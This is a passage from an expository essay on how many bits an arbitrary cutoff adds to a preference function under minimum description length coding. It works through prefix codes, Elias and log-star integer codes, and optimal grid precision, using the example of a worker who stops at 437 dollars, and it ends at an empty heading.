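# How many bits an arbitrary cutoff adds to a preference function

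## What a cutoff in a preference function is, and how simplicity is measured

A preference function, which economists and decision theorists usually call a utility function, assigns values to options and so determines which of them someone prefers. It can't be observed directly, so an observer has to infer it from the person's choices. Each guess at the function is a utility hypothesis. Many hypotheses fit the same choices equally well, and the usual advice is then to favour the simplest one, which requires a measure of simplicity. One way to measure it is to count the bits needed to write each hypothesis in an agreed code. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, traces this idea to the observation that any regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data with fewer symbols.

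Some preference functions contain a cutoff, a value of some variable at which the preference changes. For example, a guest may want to stay at a party until midnight and want to leave from then on. A cutoff is arbitrary when nothing distinguishes its value from nearby values. 11:43 p.m. would be an arbitrary cutoff, while midnight is arguably special. It seems that a measure of simplicity should penalize an arbitrary number, but a single number is short to write down. The size of the penalty should depend on how many bits the number adds.

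### A worker with a cutoff at 437 dollars

A hypothetical worker does paid jobs one after another and decides after each job whether to keep working or stop for the day. The day's earnings are a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023, so there are 1,024 possible levels. Economists have looked for real people who stop working once they reach an income target.

Under hypothesis U0, the worker always prefers to keep working. Under U1, the worker prefers to keep working while earnings are below a cutoff c and to stop once they reach c, which is 437 dollars in the worked example. Each change of preference as earnings rise is a switch, so U1 has one switch and Uk has k. Under U3, for example, the worker might prefer to keep working below 112 dollars, stop from 112 to 436, keep working from 437 to 805, and stop from 806 on. A hypothesis with many switches at unrelated cutoffs is a many-switch gerrymander.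 Each hypothesis covers every level of earnings, including those the worker has never reached.

People do not always act on their preferences, so under every hypothesis each choice departs from the stated preference with probability 0.1, independently of the other choices. Without this allowance for error, a single early stop at 200 dollars would refute both U0 and U1.

In decision analysis, "one-switch utility function" has another meaning. *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk* (Bell, 1988) uses the phrase for utility functions under which the preference between two gambles reverses at most once as the decision maker's wealth rises.

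### Code lengths and probabilities

A code gives each item in a set its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword. A description of U1 consists of a codeword for the form of the rule followed by one for the number c, and the reader must be able to tell where the first ends and the second begins. A prefix code makes this possible because none of its codewords is the beginning of another. For example, 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code. Replacing 11 with 01 would make the code ambiguous, because a reader who received 010 could not tell whether it meant 0 followed by 10 or 01 followed by 0.

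Short codewords are scarce. Whoever uses the word 0 gives up every longer word that starts with 0, which is half of them. Kraft's inequality states the exact budget: a prefix code with word lengths L1, L2, L3 and so on exists if and only if

2^−L1 + 2^−L2 + 2^−L3 + … ≤ 1.

Peter Gács, in his *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), proves this by assigning each codeword the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with it. A codeword of L bits gets an interval of length 2^−L, so 0 gets the lower half, 10 the third quarter and 11 the last quarter. Since no codeword begins another, the intervals don't overlap, and their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any list of codeword lengths for which the values of 2^−L add up to at most 1, one can cut intervals of those sizes off the line, longest first, and read the codewords off them.

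In a prefix code, the values 2^−L for codewords of L bits add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. L tosses of a fair coin also produce a given L-bit word with probability 2^−L, and each further bit halves that probability. Conversely, Grünwald explains that for any probability distribution P, there is a prefix code that gives each item x a codeword of −log₂ P(x) bits, rounded up. An item with probability 1/4 gets 2 bits, and each of M equally likely items gets log₂ M bits, rounded up if necessary. Grünwald then drops the rounding, because coding a whole sequence of choices at once adds at most one bit of rounding in total. A single choice can therefore have a length of 0.15 bits, as its share of the length of the whole sequence.

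### Two-part codes

A short hypothesis that fits badly is no bargain, so a count of bits has to include the misfit. A two-part code does this by adding two lengths,

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) the number of bits for the data D once the hypothesis is available. One can picture a sender who first transmits the hypothesis and then transmits the worker's choices in a code built on it, with short words for the expected choices and long words for the surprising ones. Minimum description length, or MDL, is the rule of picking the hypothesis with the smallest sum. The second length follows from the link between codes and probabilities: L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), so the better H predicts the data, the fewer bits they take.

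A choice by the worker that agrees with the stated preference has probability 0.9 and takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, to encode. A departure has probability 0.1 and takes about 3.32 bits. Suppose the worker makes ten decisions on Monday and ten on Tuesday, all with less than 437 dollars earned, and each day works on nine times and then stops. Sender and receiver both know the earnings at each decision, so the message has to convey only the choices. Under both U0 and U1, eighteen choices agree with the preference and two depart from it, so the message takes 18 × 0.152 + 2 × 3.322, or about 9.38 bits. The two hypotheses give different message lengths only when there is a decision at 437 dollars or more. If the worker reaches 450 dollars on Wednesday and stops, that stop takes 3.32 bits under U0 and 0.15 under U1, a difference of 3.17 bits in favour of the cutoff.

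Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, introduced this way of scoring hypotheses for a problem in taxonomy. Given measurements on a set of things (they mention six species of fur seals), they looked for the division into classes that yields the shortest message. The message describes the classes, then places each thing in its class and records how it deviates from the class average. Finer classes make the deviations smaller but take longer to describe. Wallace and Boulton also saw that the length of the part describing the classes corresponds to minus the logarithm of the hypothesis's prior probability, so the shortest total message belongs to the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, founded MDL proper. Working with time series, he showed that minimising the description length yields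 estimates of both whole-number structure parameters and real-valued parameters. A hypothesis about the worker has both kinds of parameter, since the number of switches k belongs to its structure, while the place of each switch is a quantity that could in principle be stated ever more precisely.

The method's weak spot is L(H), because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, as Grünwald warns. Sender and receiver therefore have to agree on a code before they see any data. Someone who watches the worker stop at 437 dollars and then designs a code with a one-bit codeword for 437 has only moved information from the message to the code book, without discovering a simple hypothesis.

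Researchers also disagree about what the resulting numbers mean. Wallace and Boulton take a Bayesian view and read the length of the hypothesis as a prior probability. Grünwald denies that MDL assumes simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and defends the preference for short descriptions as a good strategy when there is little data, even if the world is complicated. The calculations are the same on both views. But the odds on U1 before any evidence are only meaningful on the Bayesian view, where a cutoff lowers the prior probability as well as adding bits.

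### Shortest programs and Solomonoff's prior

A programming language is the most general code, and using one removes part of the freedom in choosing L(H). We can write each of the worker's preference functions as a string of 1,024 symbols, one for each level of earnings, with 1 for "prefers to work on" and 0 for "prefers to stop". U0 is then 1,024 ones. U1, with its cutoff at 437, is 437 ones, for levels 0 to 436, followed by 587 zeros. Either string takes 1,024 bits to write out symbol by symbol, but a short program can print it.

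Most strings of that length have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Grünwald calculates that a code can shorten at most a fraction 2^−m of all strings of a given length by more than m bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. U0 and U1 both belong to a tiny and very regular minority of the possible preference functions.

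The prefix Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can tell from the program alone where it ends. The programs therefore form a prefix code, so by Kraft's inequality the numbers 2^−K(x) add up to at most 1 over all strings. Vitányi points out in *Meaningful Information* that K is itself essentially a two-part code, in which one part picks a machine from a numbered list and the other is a program for that machine. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, but the length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x), and short programs are easy to write for strings as regular as those of U0 and U1.

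K(x) depends on the machine. The invariance theorem limits how much: for any two universal machines A and B there is a constant b such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ b for every string x.

This is because a single interpreter, placed in front of any program for A, lets that program run on B. A string's shortest program on B is therefore longer than its shortest program on A by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds with the machines swapped. The constant b does not grow with x, but it may well be larger than a difference of a few bits between two hypotheses.

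Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, built a prior probability from program lengths before the theory's other inventors, including Kolmogorov, who arrived at the notion of complexity independently. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, credit the clean form of the version used today to Leonid Levin. In this version, M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with the string x when its input is an endless series of fair coin tosses. A given program of n bits turns up with probability 2^−n, so M(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all inputs that make the machine print x, with each input cut off at the point where x is complete. Shorter programs add more to the sum. Accordingly, −log₂ M(x) is at most the length of the shortest program that prints x, and is smaller than that length by at most a logarithmic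 term. After seeing x, one expects the continuation y with probability M(xy)/M(x). Like K, M is uncomputable, but it can be approximated from below.

### Where only the prior separates the hypotheses

By Bayes's rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each hypothesis. For U0 and U1, this ratio is exactly 1 as long as every decision falls below c. The twenty decisions from Monday and Tuesday all did, so the odds remain at their prior value of 2^(L(U1) − L(U0)) to 1 in favour of U0, and any number of further decisions below c would leave them unchanged.

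The same is true of any other cutoff above the highest earnings at which the worker has made a decision so far, and of any Uk whose switches all lie in that unvisited range. But on the first day that earnings pass 437 dollars, the worker goes on with probability 0.9 under U0 and 0.1 under U1. A forecast for that day can rely only on the difference in code length between the hypotheses. How many bits does one arbitrary cutoff add, and why do many cutoffs add so many more?

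## Counting the bits that one cutoff adds

A description of U1 contains more than a description of U0, and the number 437 is only part of the surplus. As short programs, the two hypotheses are:

```
U0: prefer working
U1: if earnings < 437, prefer working; otherwise prefer the reverse
```

U1 also has a comparison with a branch, a variable name and a second preference. The cutoff adds the bits for all of these.

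### The items in the sum

The size of each item depends on the language that sender and receiver agree on. A very small one is enough for the worker. In this language, every rule opens with a codeword for its form: 1 for an unconditional preference, 010 for a rule with one switch. After an opening 1 comes a single bit for the preference, 1 for working and 0 for stopping, so U0 is 11. After an opening 010 come three bits for the variable (one of eight, such as earnings, hours worked or time of day), ten bits for the cutoff in whole dollars and one bit for the preference below the cutoff. The final bit is 0 if the preference from the cutoff on is the reverse of the first, and 1 if a different preference follows. U1 then reads

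010 000 0110110101 1 0.

The spaces are only for human readers. The receiver doesn't need them, because the opening codeword fixes the length of each part up to the final bit.

| Part of the description | Bits in U0 | Bits in U1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule (comparison and branch) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Variable | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Numeral for c | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| First preference | 1 | 1 | 0 |
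| Preference after the switch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 16 |

In general, one cutoff adds

L(U1) − L(U0) = b + log₂ V + L(c) + s

bits, where b is the extra length for the comparison and branch, V the number of variables to choose from, L(c) the length of the numeral, and s the length of whatever describes the preference after the switch. The comparison needs no separate bit for its direction. Swapping "below" for "at least" would have the same effect as swapping the two preferences, and the language already has a bit for the first preference.

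Researchers who fit if-then rules to data count bits in much the same way. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) adds up code lengths for the number of conditions in a rule, the variables in them, the operator (≥ or <) and the values. Naming a variable can take many bits if there are many candidates. In an example from *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019), four rules with one condition each, over 35 variables, take 31.12 bits. Naming the four variables takes 4 × log₂ 35, or about 20.5, of those bits.

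### What the worker prefers after the switch

For the worker, s is tiny because there are only two options, so someone who no longer prefers working must prefer stopping. The language needs the one bit only because it also allows other kinds of second preference.

These can be much longer. Suppose the worker ranks twenty ways to spend the day. An arbitrary ranking of them takes log₂(20!), or about 61 bits, but the ranking below the cutoff is the same under U0 and U1, so those bits cancel. If the ranking reverses at 437 dollars, s is still one bit, since the receiver can work out the second ranking from the first. If only two activities trade places, the sender has to say which of the 190 possible pairs it is, which takes about 7.6 more bits. If the second ranking is unrelated to the first, the sender has to write it out in full, which takes another 61 bits.

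The cutoff then adds about 77 bits in total, of which the numeral still accounts for only ten. A hypothesis on which someone acquires an unrelated set of preferences at an arbitrary point therefore has a very long description, mainly because of the new preferences and only a little because the point is arbitrary. Comparing preferences that differ only by a reversal, such as U0 and U1, shows how much a measure of simplicity penalises the cutoff itself.

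### The numeral on a known range

If the cutoff lies somewhere on a range of width R and the sender states it on a grid of width δ, there are R/δ possible values. A uniform code, with codewords of equal length, then needs

L(c) = log₂(R/δ)

bits. The worker's range is 1,024 dollars. In whole dollars, the numeral takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. In cents there are 102,400 values, which takes about 16.6 bits, and in steps of a hundred dollars about 3.4 bits are enough, though the sender can then only say 400 instead of 437. Halving δ doubles the number of values and so adds exactly one bit. Whether a finer grid is worth its bits depends on the data.

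The same count arises in the search for changepoints, the times when a series of measurements shifts abruptly, for example because someone moved the weather station. In *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi give the length of a value x of a continuous quantity with probability density f as −log₂ f(x) − log₂ δ bits. If all values on the range are equally likely, f(x) is 1/R and the length is log₂(R/δ) again. Statisticians often drop the term −log₂ δ because it is the same for every x. Dropping it doesn't affect a comparison of 437 with 438, but it does affect a comparison of U1 with U0, which has no cutoff and so no such term. Li and colleagues warn of this for models with different numbers of parameters. With limited data, an arbitrary constant in the grid width can decide which model has the shorter total length.

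The sender has to pick the cutoff from all the possible ones, even if only a few fit the worker's choices. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* explains why for decision trees, which classify cases by a series of tests. A test on eye colour only has to name the attribute, but a test such as "weight at most 73.5" also has to state a threshold. The receiver knows everyone's weight but not yet their classes, so can't tell which thresholds fit well. If N distinct weights occur in the data, there are N − 1 places for a threshold between neighbouring weights, and stating one takes log₂(N − 1) additional bits. By this count, the worker's 1,024 levels leave 1,023 places for a switch, and the numeral takes 9.999 bits instead of 10.

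Quinlan also tested whether the penalty is useful. C4.5, his program for building trees, had previously let a test choose the best of many thresholds without a penalty, which unfairly favored attributes with many distinct values. On twenty data sets, the version with the penalty made 4% fewer errors on average and built trees 12% smaller, although it did worse on four of the sets. When he added twenty attributes with random values to each data set, its average error was 10% lower than the old version's. The new version also chose thresholds by a slightly different criterion, but that change had very little effect on its own. These results are about classification, not preferences, but they suggest that a penalty of log₂(N − 1) bits is large enough to keep out many spurious cutoffs.

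As δ shrinks towards zero, log₂(R/δ) grows without limit. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* notes that a real number at infinite precision would need infinitely many bits. Some numbers are exceptions because they have short definitions. A cutoff at exactly 100π dollars has endless decimals, but "100π" describes it completely. However, there are only as many finite codewords as whole numbers, and any interval contains far more real numbers than that, so almost every exact cutoff has no finite description in any code.

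### Cutoffs without an upper limit

If an observer doesn't know the most the worker could earn in a day, they can use a universal integer code, which is a prefix code that covers every whole number. A uniform code is impossible without an upper limit, because equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers can't add up to 1. Plain binary doesn't work either, because it isn't a prefix code: 110 (6) is also the beginning of 110110101 (437).

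The simplest well-known example is the Elias gamma code, which *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) lists among the common choices. The sender writes the number in binary and puts zeros in front of it, one fewer than it has digits. Since 437 has nine binary digits, its codeword is eight zeros followed by 110110101, or 17 bits. The receiver counts the zeros before the first 1 to learn how many digits follow that 1. In general, c takes 2⌊log₂ c⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The code gives shorter codewords to small numbers, but not to round ones. The number 500, which is 111110100 in binary, also takes 17 bits, as does every other number from 256 to 511.

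The eight zeros only convey the number of digits, which the Elias delta code does in fewer bits. The sender first writes the number of digits in gamma code. For 437, this is the gamma codeword for 9, which is 0001001. The sender then writes the digits of 437 without the leading 1, which the receiver can fill in because every binary numeral starts with 1. The result is 0001001 10110101, or 15 bits. The codeword for 500 is 0001001 11110100, also 15 bits.

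*Parsimonious Inference* (2021) describes the delta code as one more step of recursion, and the step can be repeated. The Elias omega code writes the length of the number, then the length of that length, and so on. It takes 16 bits for 437, so the extra steps don't shorten the code for a number of this size, though they do for very large numbers.

Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, turned the recursion into a formula, usually called the log-star code:

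L(c) = log₂ c + log₂ log₂ c + log₂ log₂ log₂ c + … + log₂ 2.865,

where the sum only includes positive terms. The first term is for the digits of c, the second for the number of digits, the third for the length of that number, and so on. The constant, about 1.52 bits, makes the values 2^−L add up to 1. For 437, the terms are 8.77, 3.13, 1.65 and 0.72, which together with the constant make 15.8 bits.

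Rissanen turns real-valued parameters into whole numbers by dividing them by their precision. In cents, for example, the worker's cutoff is 43,700.

| Code | 437 | 500 | 43,700 (437 dollars in cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, range of 1,024 dollars | 10 | 10 | 16.6 |
| Elias gamma | 17 | 17 | 31 |
| Elias delta | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| Log-star | 15.8 | 16.0 | 23.8 |

For the worker's cutoff in whole dollars, the lack of an upper limit adds five to seven bits. The gamma code also uses two bits instead of one for each halving of δ, because halving δ doubles the number, which adds a digit and a zero. The delta code usually uses one bit per halving.

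Yan, Han and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Universal Coding of Integers*, calculate how much longer a universal code must be on average than a code designed for a known distribution. They consider all distributions in which larger numbers are never more likely than smaller ones. If the distribution is known, the shortest possible average length is about its entropy. Under a definition that goes back to Elias, a code is universal if its average length stays within some factor K of the entropy for every such distribution (or within K bits, where the entropy is below one bit). Elias showed in 1975 that the gamma code achieves K = 3. Yan and colleagues compute that the best possible K is about 2.0001.

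An example shows why no code can get below 2. Let the number 1 have probability 1 − 1/n, and let 2^n other numbers share the remaining 1/n equally. As n grows, the entropy approaches one bit. But any code needs at least one bit for the number 1 and about n bits on average for each of the others, which add n × 1/n = 1 bit to the average, so the average approaches at least two bits. An observer who doesn't know how cutoffs are distributed can thus limit the extra length to roughly a factor of two on average, as long as small cutoffs are at least as common as large ones. This factor does not bound the length of any single cutoff.

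Besides the digits, the receiver has to know how many cutoffs there are and how many digits each one has. Similarly, when Grünwald encodes a Markov chain, a model in which the next symbol depends on the last k, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the sender states k first and then the parameters. In the worker's language, the opening codewords state the number of switches plus one, because the gamma code has no word for 0, so they are the gamma codewords for 1 and 2. Stating the number of digits takes no bits as long as both sides know that earnings are whole dollars below 1,024. If they don't, the sender can announce that ten digits follow, which takes seven bits in gamma code and makes U1 23 bits longer than U0 instead of 16.

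### The code for c as a prior over cutoffs

Since an L-bit codeword corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, anyone who picks a code for c also picks a prior over cutoffs. The uniform code gives each of the worker's 1,024 values a probability of 1/1,024. The gamma code gives a cutoff of 437 dollars a probability of 1/131,072 and a cutoff of 3 dollars a probability of 1/8. Gamma codewords are shorter than the ten-bit uniform codewords for cutoffs up to 31 dollars and longer for all others.

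*Sparsification and feature selection by compressive linear regression* (2009) presents Rissanen's code as a non-informative prior, while criticising it for leaving too many possible codewords unused. That label may be fair for a general-purpose code, but the prior still heavily favours small numbers. The log-star formula gives a cutoff of one dollar a probability of about 0.35 and a cutoff of 437 dollars a probability of about 1 in 57,000. This is a poor fit for a worker's daily target, since someone who wanted to stop after one dollar would be unlikely to start work. The prior also depends on the unit, because the same formula applied to cents makes one cent the most likely cutoff.

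According to *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, the uniform code is the best, unbiased choice when there is no prior knowledge. It treats all cutoffs in its range equally, but someone has to choose the range, and raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 dollars adds two bits to every cutoff. The paper contrasts the universal code with a Poisson prior, which penalises numbers more strongly the further they are from an expected value that the user sets. Under that prior, a cutoff of 437 takes 5.7 bits if the user expects 437, and about 449 bits if the user expects 100. A universal code never imposes so large a penalty, because its code lengths grow only slowly with the size of the number.

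Changepoint researchers often use a simpler rule, which Li and colleagues trace to work by Davis and others in 2006. A whole number X takes log₂ N bits if it has a known upper bound N, and log₂ X bits if it has none. For the worker's cutoff, the rule gives 10 bits with the bound of 1,024 and 8.8 bits without it, so the numeral seems to take fewer bits when the receiver knows less. This happens because log₂ X covers only the digits and leaves out the information about where they end. As Li and colleagues point out, these lengths correspond to probabilities proportional to 1/X, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Such a prior is called improper, and by Kraft's inequality no prefix code has these lengths. *Data Discovery Using Lossless Compression-Based Sparse Representation* (2021) keeps the logarithm of the bound for the bounded case but uses log-star for the unbounded case, which avoids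 the problem once the constant is included.

Outside information can reduce the number of bits needed to specify some cutoffs. Li and colleagues study monthly temperature records, for which climatologists often have a log of station moves and instrument changes. Some logged events don't shift the measurements and some shifts aren't logged, but a changepoint is more likely in a logged month than in an unlogged one. By default, they set its prior probability at about 0.021 for logged months and 0.0042 for other months. A changepoint in a logged month is five times as likely, so it takes about log₂ 5 = 2.3 fewer bits to specify. In their simulations, using such logs improved changepoint detection.

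The same can happen with the worker. Suppose that a contract lists 24 earnings levels at which a bonus or fee falls due, and that the observer considers each of them five times as likely to be the cutoff as any unlisted level. A listed level then takes 7.8 bits, and each of the other thousand levels takes 10.1 bits, slightly more than before, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Both sides must know the list before they see the worker's choices, or the sender would have to transmit it too. If 437 is on the list, the cutoff adds 13.8 bits instead of 16, but it is no longer quite arbitrary, since the contract treats 437 differently from 436 and 438.

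## How precisely to state the cutoff

Halving the grid width δ adds one bit to the numeral for the cutoff. Whether it shortens the whole message depends on how many of the worker's choices fall near the cutoff. If the sender rounds 437 to 448, the receiver has the wrong preference for every level from 437 to 447 dollars. Choices at those levels take more bits on average, because they tend to go against the stated preference. If the worker made no choices at those levels, rounding adds no bits to the choices. The sender should add digits only as long as each one saves more bits on the choices than it adds to the numeral.

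### The best grid width

Suppose there are n choices, spread evenly over the range R of 1,024 dollars, and the true cutoff can lie anywhere between two grid points δ dollars apart. Rounding it to the nearest grid point moves it by at most δ/2, and by δ/4 on average. With n/R choices per dollar, about nδ/(4R) choices are on the wrong side of the stated cutoff on average.

A choice on the wrong side usually makes the message longer, but not always. Let ε be the worker's error rate, 0.1 in the example. With probability 1 − ε the worker follows the true preference, which looks like a departure from the stated one, so the choice takes 3.32 bits instead of 0.15. With probability ε the worker departs from the true preference and so agrees with the stated one by accident, which saves the same 3.17 bits. The average loss per misplaced choice is

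b = (1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε)

bits. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.8 × 3.17, or about 2.54. The numeral and the expected loss from rounding together take

log₂(R/δ) + nbδ/(4R)

bits. The first term falls as the grid gets coarser and the second rises in proportion to δ. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −1/(δ ln 2) + nb/(4R), is zero, which gives

δ = 4R/(nb ln 2).

| Choices n | Best δ in dollars | Bits for the numeral | Expected loss in bits | Sum |
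|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 10.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 13.5 |

At the best δ the expected loss is always 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, because δ shrinks exactly as fast as n grows.

Going through the digits one at a time gives the same result. With 100 choices, refining the grid from 64 to 32 dollars adds one bit and saves about two. Refining it again to 16 dollars adds one bit and saves only 0.99, so it is no longer worth it. Stating the cutoff to the dollar would take five more bits than the 32-dollar grid and avoid an expected loss of only two bits. A grid twice as coarse or twice as fine as the best one adds less than half a bit to the sum, so a rough idea of ε is enough to choose δ.

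The table treats earnings as continuous, but the worker earns whole dollars. Cutoffs at 436.30 and 437 dollars are the same rule for this worker, so a grid finer than one dollar saves no bits. With 10,000 choices, the sender should send 437, which takes ten bits and loses nothing to rounding. Even with 1,000 choices, the exact whole-dollar cutoff takes slightly fewer bits than the 10.2 in the table.

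The choices also limit how many digits are useful. As with thresholds in a decision tree, the sender only has to say which two neighbouring levels the cutoff lies between. Choices at n different levels leave n + 1 gaps, so naming the gap takes log₂(n + 1) bits, without any loss. For 100 choices this is 6.7 bits, slightly less than the 6.9 for the best grid. Coarse grids do better when choices are noisier. At an error rate of 0.3, a misplaced choice loses only 0.49 bits on average, and the best grid for 100 choices has a spacing of 121 dollars. The numeral then takes 3.1 bits, and the total including the expected loss is 4.5 bits, about two fewer than naming the gap.

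How precisely to state the cutoff depends on how many choices lie near it, not on the total number of choices. The twenty choices from Monday and Tuesday all fall below 437 dollars, so they don't justify adding digits to distinguish a cutoff of 437 from a higher one such as 900.

The sender and receiver can agree on the grid in advance, because δ depends on the number of choices and the levels at which they occur, not on what the worker chooses. On the Bayesian view, the number of choices affects the length of a hypothesis, and so its prior probability, because it helps determine how wide an interval of cutoffs a coarse numeral stands for. Under a uniform prior, the cutoff lies in a given interval of 23 dollars with probability 23/1,024, which corresponds to 5.5 bits. The hypothesis that the cutoff is exactly 437 dollars still has a prior probability of 1/1,024 and takes ten bits, but with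 only a hundred choices, an observer usually can't distinguish that cutoff from its neighbours.

Gao, Li and Vitányi (2000), in *Applying MDL to learn best model granularity*, describe the same trade-off for model parameters in general. Too much precision makes the model fit accidental noise as well, and too little can merge models that should stay distinct. They tested MDL's choice of granularity on two tasks. In one, a program learned to recognise a single person's handwritten characters, and they used MDL to choose the spacing of the points sampled along each stroke. In the other, they used it to choose the number of hidden nodes in a neural network that modelled a robot arm. Both times, the value selected by MDL also performed best in the experiment. Neither of these small demonstrations concerns a cutoff, but they suggest that the shortest total length is a useful guide to precision.

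### Why a sharp cutoff takes log n bits and most parameters half as many

At the best grid width, the numeral for the cutoff takes

log₂ n + log₂(b ln 2/4)

bits. The second term doesn't depend on n, and at ε = 0.1 it is −1.19. Ten times as many choices therefore add 3.32 bits to the numeral, as long as the levels of earnings are fine enough for the extra digits to matter.

Most numbers in statistical models need only half as many additional bits. The worker's error rate is an example. So far the receiver has known it, but suppose the sender has to state it. A stated value that misses ε by a small amount d adds about

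nd²/(2 ln 2 · ε(1 − ε))

bits to the choices. On a grid of width δ, the average of d² is δ²/12, and minimising the sum gives a best width of √(12ε(1 − ε)/n). This is about 0.033 for 1,000 choices and 0.010 for 10,000. On a range from 0 to 1, the numeral takes 4.9 bits with 1,000 choices and 6.6 with 10,000, so its length grows like ½ log₂ n. The general rule goes back to Rissanen: an estimate of a real-valued parameter from N observations takes about ½ log₂ N bits. Lu, Lund and Lee (2010), in *An MDL Approach to the Climate Segmentation Problem*, use it for the trend and the average levels in a temperature series.

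The two lengths differ because the fit is more sensitive to a small error in the cutoff than to one in the error rate. Near the best error rate, the fit is almost flat, so the loss grows with the square of the error. An error of size 1/√n loses about the same number of bits whatever n is, so there is no point in stating the rate much more precisely. Near a sharp cutoff, the loss grows in proportion to the error, since each additional dollar puts another n/R choices on the wrong side. To keep the loss constant, the error has to shrink like 1/n. That requires a grid of about n points for the cutoff, or log₂ n bits, compared with about √n points for the error rate, or ½ log₂ n bits.

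An observer can locate a sharp cutoff this precisely. As the stated cutoff moves up from its true place, each choice it passes makes the fit worse with probability 0.9, and better by the same amount with probability 0.1. The total change in fit is a random walk with a downward drift, and the chance that it ever rises above its starting point is 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. The same is true when the cutoff moves down. With many choices on both sides, the probability that no other cutoff fits better than the true one is therefore (8/9)², or about 79%. With more data, the estimate typically misses by about the same number of choices, but neighbouring choices are closer together, so the miss in dollars shrinks like 1/n.

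Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *Change-Point Detection and Data Segmentation Chapter*, give the corresponding result for a signal that is constant between sudden jumps, with added Gaussian noise. If the jumps keep a fixed size and the stretches between them grow in proportion to n, the best methods locate each changepoint to within a number of observations that stays bounded as n increases. No method can find the exact location every time unless the noise vanishes or the jumps grow. Placing the changepoint one observation too late changes the prediction for only that observation, so there is very little evidence to distinguish neighbouring locations.

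### When the preference changes gradually

These results assume a sharp switch. Suppose instead that the probability of working on falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.1 over a span of 100 dollars centred on 437. Moving the centre by a few dollars then changes the probabilities within the span only slightly, and it reverses the predicted preference only for the choices closest to the centre, where the worker is nearly indifferent. The loss again grows with the square of the error, as it does for an ordinary parameter. With 1,000 choices, the best grid spacing for the centre is about 19 dollars instead of 2.3, and the numeral takes 5.8 bits instead of 8.8.

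But the sender now also has to state the width of the span. If the width can be anything up to 1,024 dollars, this takes about another four bits. The length of each numeral grows like ½ log₂ n, so their total length grows like log₂ n, as the single numeral for a sharp cutoff does. With 1,000 choices, the two numerals take about ten bits, slightly more than the sharp cutoff takes. So making a switch gradual doesn't remove the penalty on it, even though no single dollar amount marks the switch any more. It saves bits only if the receiver already knows how wide such spans usually are.

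Ng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series*, prove a similar contrast for time series whose behaviour drifts smoothly between changepoints. A parameter of the series changes abruptly at a jump, while at a kink it is continuous but its slope changes. The error in their estimate of a jump's location is a bounded number of observations, however long the series is, and follows the maximum of a two-sided random walk like the one above. For a kink, the error grows like √T observations, where T is the length of the series. As a fraction of the series, the error shrinks like 1/T for a jump and 1/√T for a kink. The ends of the worker's 100-dollar span are kinks in this sense.

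### A lower bound for every code

A code doesn't have to state the cutoff. Sender and receiver can instead average the probability of the choices over all possible cutoffs and use a code based on that average. This moves the log₂ n bits into the encoding of the choices rather than eliminating them.

Merhav (1993), in *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters*, proved this for sequences whose statistics change abruptly at unknown points. He measured redundancy, the extra bits a code uses because the receiver doesn't already know the source. For a sequence of n symbols, the smallest achievable redundancy is log₂ n bits per transition plus ½ log₂ n bits for each unknown parameter of a segment. The bound applies to every code that a receiver can decode unambiguously, including codes that average over cutoffs. It holds for almost every combination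 of parameters and transition points, but there can be rare exceptions, such as a cutoff to which the code happens to assign few bits.

Merhav also showed that a code can attain the bound even when the length of the sequence isn't known in advance. Willems's *Coding for a binary independent piecewise-identically-distributed source* (1996) gives two codes that don't need the length in advance, for a setting very close to the worker's. The symbols are binary and independent, and the probability of a 1 changes occasionally. Both codes average over where the changes could occur, and neither limits how many there are. One attains Merhav's bound of log₂ T bits per transition, where T is the length of the sequence. The other needs less memory and computation, but Willems could only prove that it uses at most 3/2 log₂ T bits per transition. For a sequence of 1,000 choices, these figures are 10 and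 15 bits. In his simulations, the two codes had almost the same redundancy.

The grid calculation agrees closely with the bound. At ε = 0.1, the numeral and the expected loss from rounding add up to log₂ n + 0.26 bits.

### Imprecise cut-points

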